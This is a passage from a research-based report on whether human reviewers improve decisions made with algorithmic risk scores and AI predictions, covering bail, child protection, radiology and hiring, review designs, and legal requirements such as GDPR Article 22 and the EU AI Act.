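Even at equal release rates, the PSA might not have outperformed the commissioners in Dane County. It used fewer facts than the tool in the mid-Atlantic city, and it did poorly at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Dane County. The commissioners there could also hear from a defence lawyer, which may have given them more useful private information than the mid-Atlantic judges had, or they may have been better at the task than those judges.

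Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates and new arrests into one measure, while the Dane County researchers looked at each outcome separately. Only Angelova and colleagues counted people as released if they paid their bail. They also relied on extrapolation, which the Dane County researchers avoided by reporting a range.

The Dane County data are public, and the method can evaluate any rule that uses recorded facts. A researcher could raise the PSA's cut-off until it recommended cash bail for 25.2% of defendants, the same share as the judges, and then compare its decisions with theirs again. The range of possible results might be too wide to show which did better, because a more lenient PSA would recommend releasing more of the people whom judges gave cash bail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released without it.

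## Child protection, medicine and hiring compared with the courts

In Dane County, giving judges a score changed some of their decisions without clearly improving them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a similar trial in child protection, where access to a score does seem to have helped.

### Teams of social workers in Colorado

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a child protection agency has to decide whether to send an investigator. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning, go through the new reports, look up each family's history and decide together. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

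From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. The score ran from 1 to 20 and ranked children by their chance of entering foster care within two years. Like the PSA, it came from a logistic regression. But it had several hundred possible inputs, mostly about the household's past contact with the agency. The score didn't use the new allegation. Its area under the curve was 0.76, slightly higher than those of the pretrial tools.

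An agency may never learn that a child it didn't investigate came to harm, so the researchers used hospital records to measure harm. These records exist whether or not the agency investigated, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index.

Among the 4,681 children in the trial, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care than for other children. Injury admissions fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming, since the researchers preregistered the six kinds of visit but not the index that combines them, and they found no detectable change in new reports or foster care placements.

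Teams that could see the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, though they didn't investigate more children overall or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when teams couldn't see the score, and on about 11% when they could. Among children with the top score whom the teams didn't investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score and 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.07).

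A score can improve decisions in this way even if nobody follows it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Words such as "new" and "prior" became somewhat more common in the teams' notes. The teams may also have asked whether a visit would help, which is a different question from how much danger a child is in. Within the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit to them might have added little.

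The trial measures the effect of giving teams the score. To estimate what the teams add to the score, Grimon and Mills compared the teams' choices with those the algorithm would have made by itself if it had selected the same share of cases, 30%. Where the choices matched, they knew the child's outcome. Where only the team chose to investigate, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have selected the case, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

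Teams with the score did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm, unless a visit had implausibly large benefits. The paper's abstract says that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the abstract suggests.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar score in August 2016. A software fault then gave the algorithm some wrong inputs, often a zero in place of a count of past events. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether call screeners followed wrong scores.

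The study covered 11,802 reports in which the screener had a choice. The tool labelled a case a mandatory investigation when the child's predicted risk of foster care was in the top bands, but with a supervisor's approval a screener could still decline to investigate. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.

The pattern was stronger when the fault made scores too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% if the correct score was higher and around 30% if it wasn't. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group and to 15% in the second. The screeners' choices therefore matched both the correct scores and what investigators found. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated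 these cases about as often as cases with correct scores.

The screeners took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, the share of cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those that the correct score put in the mandatory group, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners coped well because they heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to do the job without a score. But the algorithm may have lacked much of what they knew only because of the fault. If it receives a zero when there were four earlier reports, anyone who reads the file can improve on its score, and may have nothing to add once the fault is repaired. Screeners who gave some weight to their own reading of each case would depart more from wrong scores than from correct ones, even if they noticed no mistakes.

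### Racial gaps in investigations

Cheng and co-authors used data from the same county to study racial gaps in who gets investigated. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives their new figures for cases where screeners had a choice.

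| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that screeners reduced the racial disparity in the tool's decisions. The first row suggests a more modest conclusion, that the screeners' own gap hardly changed when the tool arrived. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one in Dane County, because the simulated rule is stricter than the people. It would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the screeners investigated about 47%. Strictness probably does not fully explain the difference in disparity, since the tool would have investigated Black children at 1.36 times the rate for white children, compared with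 1.16 times for the screeners.

A narrower gap doesn't show that screeners added information about risk. They may have known something about the families that the score missed, or they may have deliberately given the score less weight because they thought it relied too much on past reports. Accuracy data might help separate these explanations, but correcting the data reversed which was more accurate. The original analysis found that the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%, while the corrected figures are 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

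### Radiologists with useful information of their own

Unlike the research on screeners in Allegheny County, the radiology experiment mentioned earlier controlled what its 227 professional participants knew (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*).

The radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI didn't receive. The AI was a neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays and was far more complex than any of the court scores. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

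The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, and seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so the AI and the radiologists each had something to contribute. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved them, but uncertain ones made them worse.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by nine. A radiologist who sees the shadow puts the chance at 50%, and the AI's estimate is also 50%. The combined estimate should stay at 50% if the AI relied on the same shadow, but rise to 90% if it relied on independent evidence.

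| What the AI reacted to | Best estimate | Radiologist who treats the AI as independent, at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 75% |
| Something unrelated and equally strong | 90% | 75% |

The radiologist's estimate is too high in the first case and too low in the second. Agarwal and colleagues show that treating the two opinions as independent can make the AI's predictions harmful, whereas giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself, because the radiologist would still gain something from them. They calculate that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases are best left either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

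An AI prediction may also lead people to rely less on what only they know. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper, describes another experiment with radiologists and chest X-rays. Without AI, clinical history improved their judgements most when it was most valuable. When they saw the history and the AI's prediction together, their judgements in those same cases moved further from the fully informed answer.

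Doctors may be worse than the Allegheny screeners at resisting wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America reports an experiment in which physicians were right in 85% to 93% of cases when the AI's advice was correct, depending on the type of explanation the AI gave, but in only 24% to 26% when the advice was wrong. The cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, so trust in the AI may not explain the whole drop.

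### Recruiters who override a test

Hiring managers have interviews and résumés as well as test scores, so they too might have information an algorithm lacks. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. (The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018, but the figures here come from the 2017 working paper.) Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and a proprietary algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

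The main measure of success was how long people stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms had to pay for several weeks of training. After a firm introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the test contained useful information.

The researchers then looked at "exceptions", such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. Recruiters who made more exceptions had worse results, though they should have had better ones if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Among recruiters at the same location, for each standard deviation increase in a recruiter's rate of exceptions (about 10 percentage points), the people hired stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

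The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. This error is less likely in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result was similar when the researchers looked only at those pools. They also found some applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among these applicants, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. The greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

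The researchers found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour, which they had data on for about a quarter of hires. Recruiters therefore did not appear to be getting more productive workers in return for shorter stays.

Like the New York judges, the recruiters may have known something useful even though their overall results were poor. But a high override rate was a sign of poor results among these recruiters, and not among judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

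### When people and algorithms do better together

In the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. According to Grimon and Mills, its results also suggest that a team is more likely to outperform both when people are better at the task than the algorithm and know where their own expertise lies.

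The radiology experiment fits this pattern, since the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists and didn't help them on average. The mid-Atlantic city also fits, since the algorithm outperformed most judges there. But the emergency doctors showed that people can have information an algorithm lacks without being more accurate than it is. Greater accuracy may make people less likely to make a good prediction worse, but it may not be what gives them information to add.

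The table compares the settings on four conditions that might matter.

| | Bail | Child protection | Radiology | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information that predicts the outcome | Some, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used it badly or had too little | The new allegation and details from the call | Clinical history, which improved diagnoses | Interviews and résumés, of doubtful value |
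| Feedback on past decisions | Slow, and none about people detained | Partial, for example when someone reports a family again | Limited, because most chest conditions have no definitive test | Limited, because recruiters rarely supervise the people they hire |
| Time per case | Often a few minutes | In Colorado, at least 15 minutes for about a quarter of cases | Unclear | Unclear |
| Knowledge of what the algorithm omits | Mid-Atlantic judges saw a list of every factor in the score | Colorado teams knew the inputs and trained on examples | Radiologists didn't allow for the shared X-ray | Recruiters saw a colour from a proprietary formula |

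No study has varied all four conditions across these settings, so most of this comparison is inference, some of it by the researchers themselves. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an interview study of pretrial agencies, contrasts judges' overrides, which can disadvantage Black or older defendants, with overrides in child welfare, which may reduce racial gaps and improve accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers might correct mistaken beliefs if they regularly worked with the people they hired, and that private information may be worth more in skilled jobs.

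Private information can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists had plenty of it and still gained nothing on average from the AI. Feedback doesn't explain why Colorado did better than the courts either, because feedback was poor in all of these settings. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in each of the first three quarters of their trial, so their results show no sign that the teams were learning over time.

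Time is a more plausible explanation. In Colorado, nearly all of the benefit came from cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams talk longest about difficult cases, and a score that summarises a complicated history may help most with those cases, however long the team discusses them. Researchers would have to vary the time allowed for discussion to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

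Knowing what the algorithm omits probably helps too, and Grimon and Mills partly credit it for the results in Colorado. But a list of inputs isn't enough, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city had one and still gave extra weight to parole status, which the score already counted. A clear separation between the human's information and the algorithm's may matter more. In Colorado, the score covered the family's past and the teams had the new allegation, so a worker could treat the allegation as mostly new information. By contrast, a radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, and a bail judge reads a report that mixes the charge description with the facts behind the score. Grimon and Mills say the agency deliberately kept the algorithm's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own judgement mattered.

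In some courts, the information people add is hard to separate, even in principle, from what the score already includes. Riley reports that pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants and decide what counts as having a job, which affects the score. One officer counted informal work of 20 hours a week, whether or not the person paid tax on it. A judge who hears in court that a defendant does odd jobs can't easily tell whether the officer has already counted them.

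The Colorado result could also have a simpler explanation, that teams made the decisions and had to agree on them, while a bail judge decides alone. Grimon and Mills had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams. The score seemed to help larger teams more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

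## Ways of arranging review so that people add information

An agency can decide when its staff see a score, what they see with it, what question they answer and which cases they review, but it can't control what they notice in a file. Each measure in the table is meant to prevent a particular mistake. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from studies of laypeople or from theory.

| Measure | Mistake it tries to prevent | Main evidence |
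|---|---|---|
| Record the reviewer's view before showing the score | Adopting the score without reading the file | Experiments with laypeople |
| Identify what the score already counts | Double counting, and averaging at a fixed rate | Experiments with laypeople |
| Show selected facts instead of a score | Losing track of what a single number includes | Theory and a simulation |
| Let a model weight the reviewer's view | Giving private information too much or too little weight | Past diagnoses by radiologists, and an experiment with laypeople |
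| Show the score only where it should help | Abandoning a good first estimate | Experiments with laypeople |
| Give each case to a person or an algorithm, but not both | Combining the two badly | A calculation from an experiment with radiologists |
| Require a reason or a supervisor's approval | Overriding on a weak hunch | Use by courts and agencies, without a separate test |

### Asking for a view before showing the score

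A judge who must record her own estimate of risk before seeing the score has to read the file first. Researchers can later use her estimates to check whether she knew anything the score lacked. In Green and Chen's follow-up experiment, laypeople predicted misconduct most accurately when they estimated the risk before seeing the score.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* used the same task with 1,096 new participants, who each assessed 50 defendants. Accuracy, measured as 1 minus squared error, averaged 0.770 among people who made a first estimate and then always saw the score, and 0.719 among people who never saw a score.

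But the first estimates did not stay independent of the algorithm. People who never saw a score put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of predictions, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its score in every case almost stopped doing so too, even in their first estimates. A judge who has read thousands of scores may likewise write down a first estimate that is heavily influenced by them.

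The extra step takes time, which is scarce when a judge has a few minutes per case. It also leaves a record. A judge who wrote 60% and then released a man who was arrested again would have to explain the release, so she might learn to write lower numbers.

### Asking only for what the score lacks

The judge who knew about the bus ticket averaged her own estimate with the score. She would have done better to start at the score of 40% and ask how far the ticket should move it.

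In the third experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Errors fell by 34%, compared with 25% when people only saw which features the algorithm used.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than asking them for their own forecast. The paper proves that this leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

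A judge might read the same criminal record as a 20% risk on one day and a 35% risk on another. If she gives an overall estimate, the court can't tell how much of it reflects information outside the score and how much reflects this day-to-day variation. If she is asked only about information outside the score, her reading of the record has less chance to affect the answer, and in most files she can say that she has nothing to add.

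The judge has to know exactly what the score includes, and it is hard to tell whether it already covers a note such as "well known to police". She also has to estimate how strongly a bus ticket predicts a missed hearing, though she may have seen only a few such cases.

A list of inputs shows reviewers what information the algorithm did and didn't use. This is different from explaining a particular score. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the recorded facts and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can help only by correcting mistakes in how real people use them. They cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

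There is little evidence from professionals. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave extra weight to parole status even though they had a list of the score's inputs. The Colorado trial compared cases with and without the score, so it can't show how much the teams' training helped.

### Showing facts in place of a score

An algorithm could also point the reviewer to a few facts and leave the prediction to her. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this approach in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. The reviewer has time for only a few facts, so the algorithm, which has the whole record, chooses which ones to show in each case. They argue that she can combine her private information with facts more easily than with a bare prediction. She can also check the facts against the record, which she can't always do with a summary written by a language model.

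Suppose 5% of defendants have a past violent conviction, 50% have another open case, the two are unrelated, and the reader has time for one fact. A court that had to show the same fact in every file would show whether the defendant has another open case, because that is harder to guess. An algorithm that chooses separately for each file would show the violent conviction when there is one, because it is more surprising, and otherwise show whether there is another open case. In the model, showing the most surprising facts is the best rule when facts like these are independent and the reader takes them at face value.

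If the algorithm shows the man's open-case status, a reader who knows the rule can infer that he has no violent conviction. Guo and Spiess call this reader sophisticated. A naive reader considers only the fact she sees and still assumes a 5% chance of a violent conviction.

The best algorithm for one reader can be bad for the other. Suppose a minor fact adds 1 percentage point to a person's risk and a major fact adds 20. Each is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. The algorithm can show only one fact, and it shows the minor fact when exactly one of the two is present.

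| Facts present | What the algorithm shows | Sophisticated reader's error | Naive reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Major fact absent | None | 0.5 points |
| Minor only | Minor fact present | None | 10 points |
| Major only | Minor fact absent | None | 10 points |
| Both | Major fact present | None | 0.5 points |

The sophisticated reader can always work out both facts, but the naive reader does badly whenever she sees the minor fact, because she has to guess the major one. If the algorithm always showed the major fact, both readers would be wrong by half a point in every case.

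Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. The ideal rule for a sophisticated reader tends to work like a secret code, and finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For a naive reader, a computer can simply try each small set of facts.

Showing more facts can also mislead a naive reader. Suppose a third of defendants have only an open case, a third have only a missed hearing, and a third have neither. When this reader sees that a man has no open case, he raises his estimate of the chance that the man missed a hearing from a third to a half. If the man has neither and the algorithm can show only one fact, it does better to show nothing.

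Guo and Spiess tested several rules for choosing which facts to show, using survey data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and a mathematical model of a naive reader instead of real people. The model estimated each home's value and other characteristics, and an error of 1 meant it did no better than with no facts. Showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16, which was better than showing all 43 available facts (0.24).

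These gains are probably larger than a court could expect. The algorithm used each home's actual value, which it couldn't show, to pick facts that would lead the reader towards the right answer. A court's algorithm would have to use a prediction of what the defendant will do, and if that prediction was wrong, it could pick facts that made the wrong answer look convincing.

### Letting a model weight the human's view

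A court or hospital could also collect a person's prediction and use a model to weight it. Alur and colleagues sort cases into groups within which none of the available algorithms can predict the outcome much better than chance. Within each group, they fit a simple model of how the outcome varies with the person's prediction. The model gives the prediction no weight in groups where it is useless, and can give it a negative weight where, for example, a judge tends to detain the safer people.

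They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and the readings of three radiologists. They took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis. On average, the three radiologists did no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 patients, and the published accuracy rates imply that 42 of these patients did not have the condition.

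One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but also wrongly cleared 17 of the 106 who did have it. Following the radiologist would therefore have produced 41 mistakes instead of 42. The opinion was more useful as evidence than as a decision:

| Radiologist's opinion | Patients | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 113 | 79% |
| No collapsed lung | 35 | 49% |
| All patients in the group | 148 | 72% |

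A model could use 79% and 49% in place of 72% for everyone, which would lower the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. (This overstates the gain slightly, because the same patients supply both the estimates and the test.) Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any of the algorithms within such a group is at least about

4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the human's prediction and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how closely the two move together. For this radiologist, the formula guarantees an improvement of about 0.012.

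The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information in this test. They must have seen something in the image that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might learn to detect it. In a second test, laypeople looked at photos of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. A model using features of the photos was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, yet the participants' guesses added information to the model.

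The method would be hard to use for bail because it needs outcomes to learn from, and selective labels leave some of them missing. Alur and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to settings where a prediction changes the outcome, as a bail decision does. The method also takes the final decision away from the person, and they caution that people may be essential for accountability even where a model predicts better. A judge who knows that a formula will discount her opinion may also put less effort into forming one.

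### Choosing the cases and the moments for advice

Agarwal and colleagues propose giving most X-rays either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This avoids the errors people make when they combine their own judgment with the AI's prediction, but it loses any information that only the other would have added. It also requires a way to tell in advance which cases should go to the radiologist and which to the AI. The 148 X-rays are an example of a group worth sending to a person, because the algorithms all agreed and were often wrong.

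Sending people fewer cases would give them more time for each. Schechtman and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

A less drastic option is to leave every case with a person and show the score only sometimes. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions by laypeople. The model uses the case, the score and the person's first estimate, and shows the score only if it predicts that the score will be closer to the actual outcome than the person's estimate. The table gives the results.

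| When people saw the score | Average accuracy | Weight on the score when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.79 |

(The last row is a ceiling that no court could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.)

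With the trained model, people saw the risk score in 37% of cases and predicted better than people who always saw it. They still predicted zero risk about as often as people who never saw a score. But the risk score alone averaged about 0.80, and because about a third of the defendants committed misconduct, answering 30% every time would have averaged about 0.78.

The researchers also report that people with selective advice beat the algorithm on a second measure, 1 minus the plain error. That measure is a poor way to judge risk estimates, because someone who rated every defendant at zero would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment.

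The model's training may have created a related problem. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so a very low guess is usually closer to the outcome than the score is, even if it was a bad estimate. A model trained on this comparison will tend not to show the score when someone guesses low. With selective advice, people gave a risk of 30% or below to 51% of the defendants who went on to commit misconduct, compared with 42% when they always saw the score. They also overrated fewer of the defendants who stayed out of trouble, so whether a court would want this change depends on how it weighs the two errors.

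McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) study algorithms that can withhold a recommendation, and test several designs in an online experiment that simulates hiring. They argue that their framework can explain which designs did better and help build ones in which people and algorithms complement each other.

A designer could also fit the score to the way people already use it. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The best score for the first doctor is the one that makes the fewest errors on patients without high blood pressure, which may not be the best for the second. They prove that a single score can be close to the best for many such users if simple rules describe when each user ignores it. This makes the score more useful where people follow it, but doesn't improve their decisions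 when they override it.

### Reasons, approval and feedback

Courts and agencies already use rules to discourage weak overrides. Kentucky introduced its requirement to give a reason, however brief, at the same time as the recommendation, so the requirement's separate effect is unknown.

A stricter form could require the judge to name a fact that the score doesn't count. That would expose some double counting, such as the officer's note in the mid-Atlantic city that a defendant was already on pretrial release. But almost any file contains something a judge could give as a reason, as the unusual rulings in Harris County suggest.

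Requiring a second person's approval makes an override harder without forbidding it. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, but they still declined more often when the software fault had produced the mandatory label, so the rule did not stop them from resisting wrong scores. But approval may do little about a bias that supervisors share. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city needed approval too, and nearly all the overrides they advised were harsher than the recommendation.

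Feedback on each outcome did not help the laypeople in Green and Chen's experiment. A single outcome is weak evidence about a risk estimate, since a man with a 30% risk of misconduct will usually commit none, whether or not the judge had a good reason to release him. A judge would learn more by taking all the people she released against a recommendation and comparing their misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm predicted.

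### How many overrides reveal a good judge

A court could use the same comparison to limit overrides by judges with poor records, but it would need many cases to tell skill from luck. Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for a group of people, each with a 40% risk of misconduct if released, and a judge overrides it and releases some of them. If she picks them at random, about 40% of those she releases will commit misconduct, and if she has useful information, fewer will.

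The court wants a test that a judge who picks at random would pass at most 5% of the time and a good judge would pass about 80% of the time. The number of overrides required for the test depends on how much better than random the good judge's picks are.

| Misconduct among people the good judge releases | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 40 |
| 30% | About 150 |
| 35% | About 600 |

With 150 overrides, for example, a judge would pass if no more than 49 of the people she released committed misconduct. The calculation assumes that the court knows the 40% figure and fixes the number of overrides in advance, that cases are independent, and that the judge's skill doesn't change. In practice, the 40% is hard to know because few judges release everyone in a high-risk group, which is the problem of selective labels.

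Over three and a half years, judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided about 610 cases each on average and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them, or about 110 cases. Some of those overrides were detentions, which have no outcome to check, so the average judge would not have reached 150 usable overrides. A court that tested 60 judges who all chose their overrides at random should also expect two or three to pass by luck. One in five good judges would fail and lose discretion they had used well.

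Courts could gather evidence faster by testing the reasons judges give for overrides rather than each judge's record. The city's judges made about 6,800 overrides, so a reason they gave in one override out of ten would appear in about 680 cases. For example, judges might release some people because a relative offered to bring them to court. If those people missed fewer hearings than others with similar records, the court could tell every judge to ask about relatives, or add the question to the score.

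## What the findings mean for required human review of AI outputs

Many laws let an algorithm influence a decision about someone only if a person reviews its output. Rules meant to catch mistakes this way usually rely on the reviewer to have information the system lacks, recognize when it matters, and be free to act on it. The Utah judge with a one-line affidavit had almost no information to add. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a detailed report but overrode the algorithm for the wrong people. A judge who expects blame for releasing someone against a recommendation may ignore a good reason to do so.

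Small failures at each step of a review add up. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes. A reviewer has relevant information about 40 of them, recognises that it matters in 20, and feels free to correct 15. If she also reverses 20 correct outputs, 105 mistakes remain after her review.

### A score with a warning attached

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing, but said that the score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. However, the court let judges consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to separate from deciding whom to imprison.

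Any report that contains the score must warn the judge about its limits. The company keeps the weights secret, and the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals. Nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

These warnings give a judge reason to trust every score a little less, but they don't help her tell which scores are wrong. If she responds by moving every score halfway towards her own estimate, she will discount the accurate scores as much as the inaccurate ones.

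The secrecy also makes double counting hard to avoid. Loomis's sentencing judge cited his criminal history and his record on supervision, along with the risk assessment. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, past failure on supervision can raise the COMPAS violence score, so the judge may have counted it twice. The requirement for independent reasons doesn't prevent this, because a fact can justify a sentence by itself and still be part of the score.

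The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court relied on this when it upheld the sentence. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a contradiction in this reasoning. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so judges have no reason to use one if it may only confirm the sentences they would have given anyway. The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because the court also let judges use the score to set conditions of supervision, where it could change a decision without lengthening a prison term.

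### When producing a score counts as deciding

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

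The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each result and approve it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a related problem. It is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved.

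A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and weights because they were trade secrets. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score to the woman because it wouldn't have counted as making a decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it generally didn't have the information.

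The ruling doesn't specify how often a reviewer must follow a score before she counts as drawing strongly on it. Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance because it can be high even when reviewers haven't seen the score. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where they hadn't seen it. To measure reliance, a regulator would need to compare decisions made with and without the score.

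Green notes that guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and an EU advisory body nonetheless suggests treating a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer reverses 30 decisions, correcting 24 mistakes and introducing 6, so 32 mistakes remain. Her colleague reverses 200, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 170, so 190 remain. The first reviewer's decisions are more likely to be treated as solely automated because she agrees with the system 97% of the time, even though she leaves far fewer mistakes. The evidence from real decisions also gives little reason to reward overrides. Skilled and unskilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm about equally often, and recruiters who made more exceptions to the hiring test had worse results.

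The text of Article 22 may change. The European Commission's proposed reforms would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped that change.

### Telling reviewers about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to addressing the problems researchers have found in courts. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, including some used by courts and police, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

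No one can yet say how well this requirement works, because the EU has postponed it. Parliament and the member states agreed on a new timeline in May 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

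Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Warning people against relying too much on an algorithm could also backfire if they already rely on it too little. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city who wrongly overrode the algorithm needed better reasons for overriding it, and encouraging them to do so more often could have made their decisions worse.

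The requirement that reviewers understand the system's limits looks more promising, if it means telling them which facts the system has already used. A list of those facts helped people in the demand-prediction experiment, but judges in the mid-Atlantic city had one and still gave extra weight to parole status.

### Whether review makes a bad tool look safe

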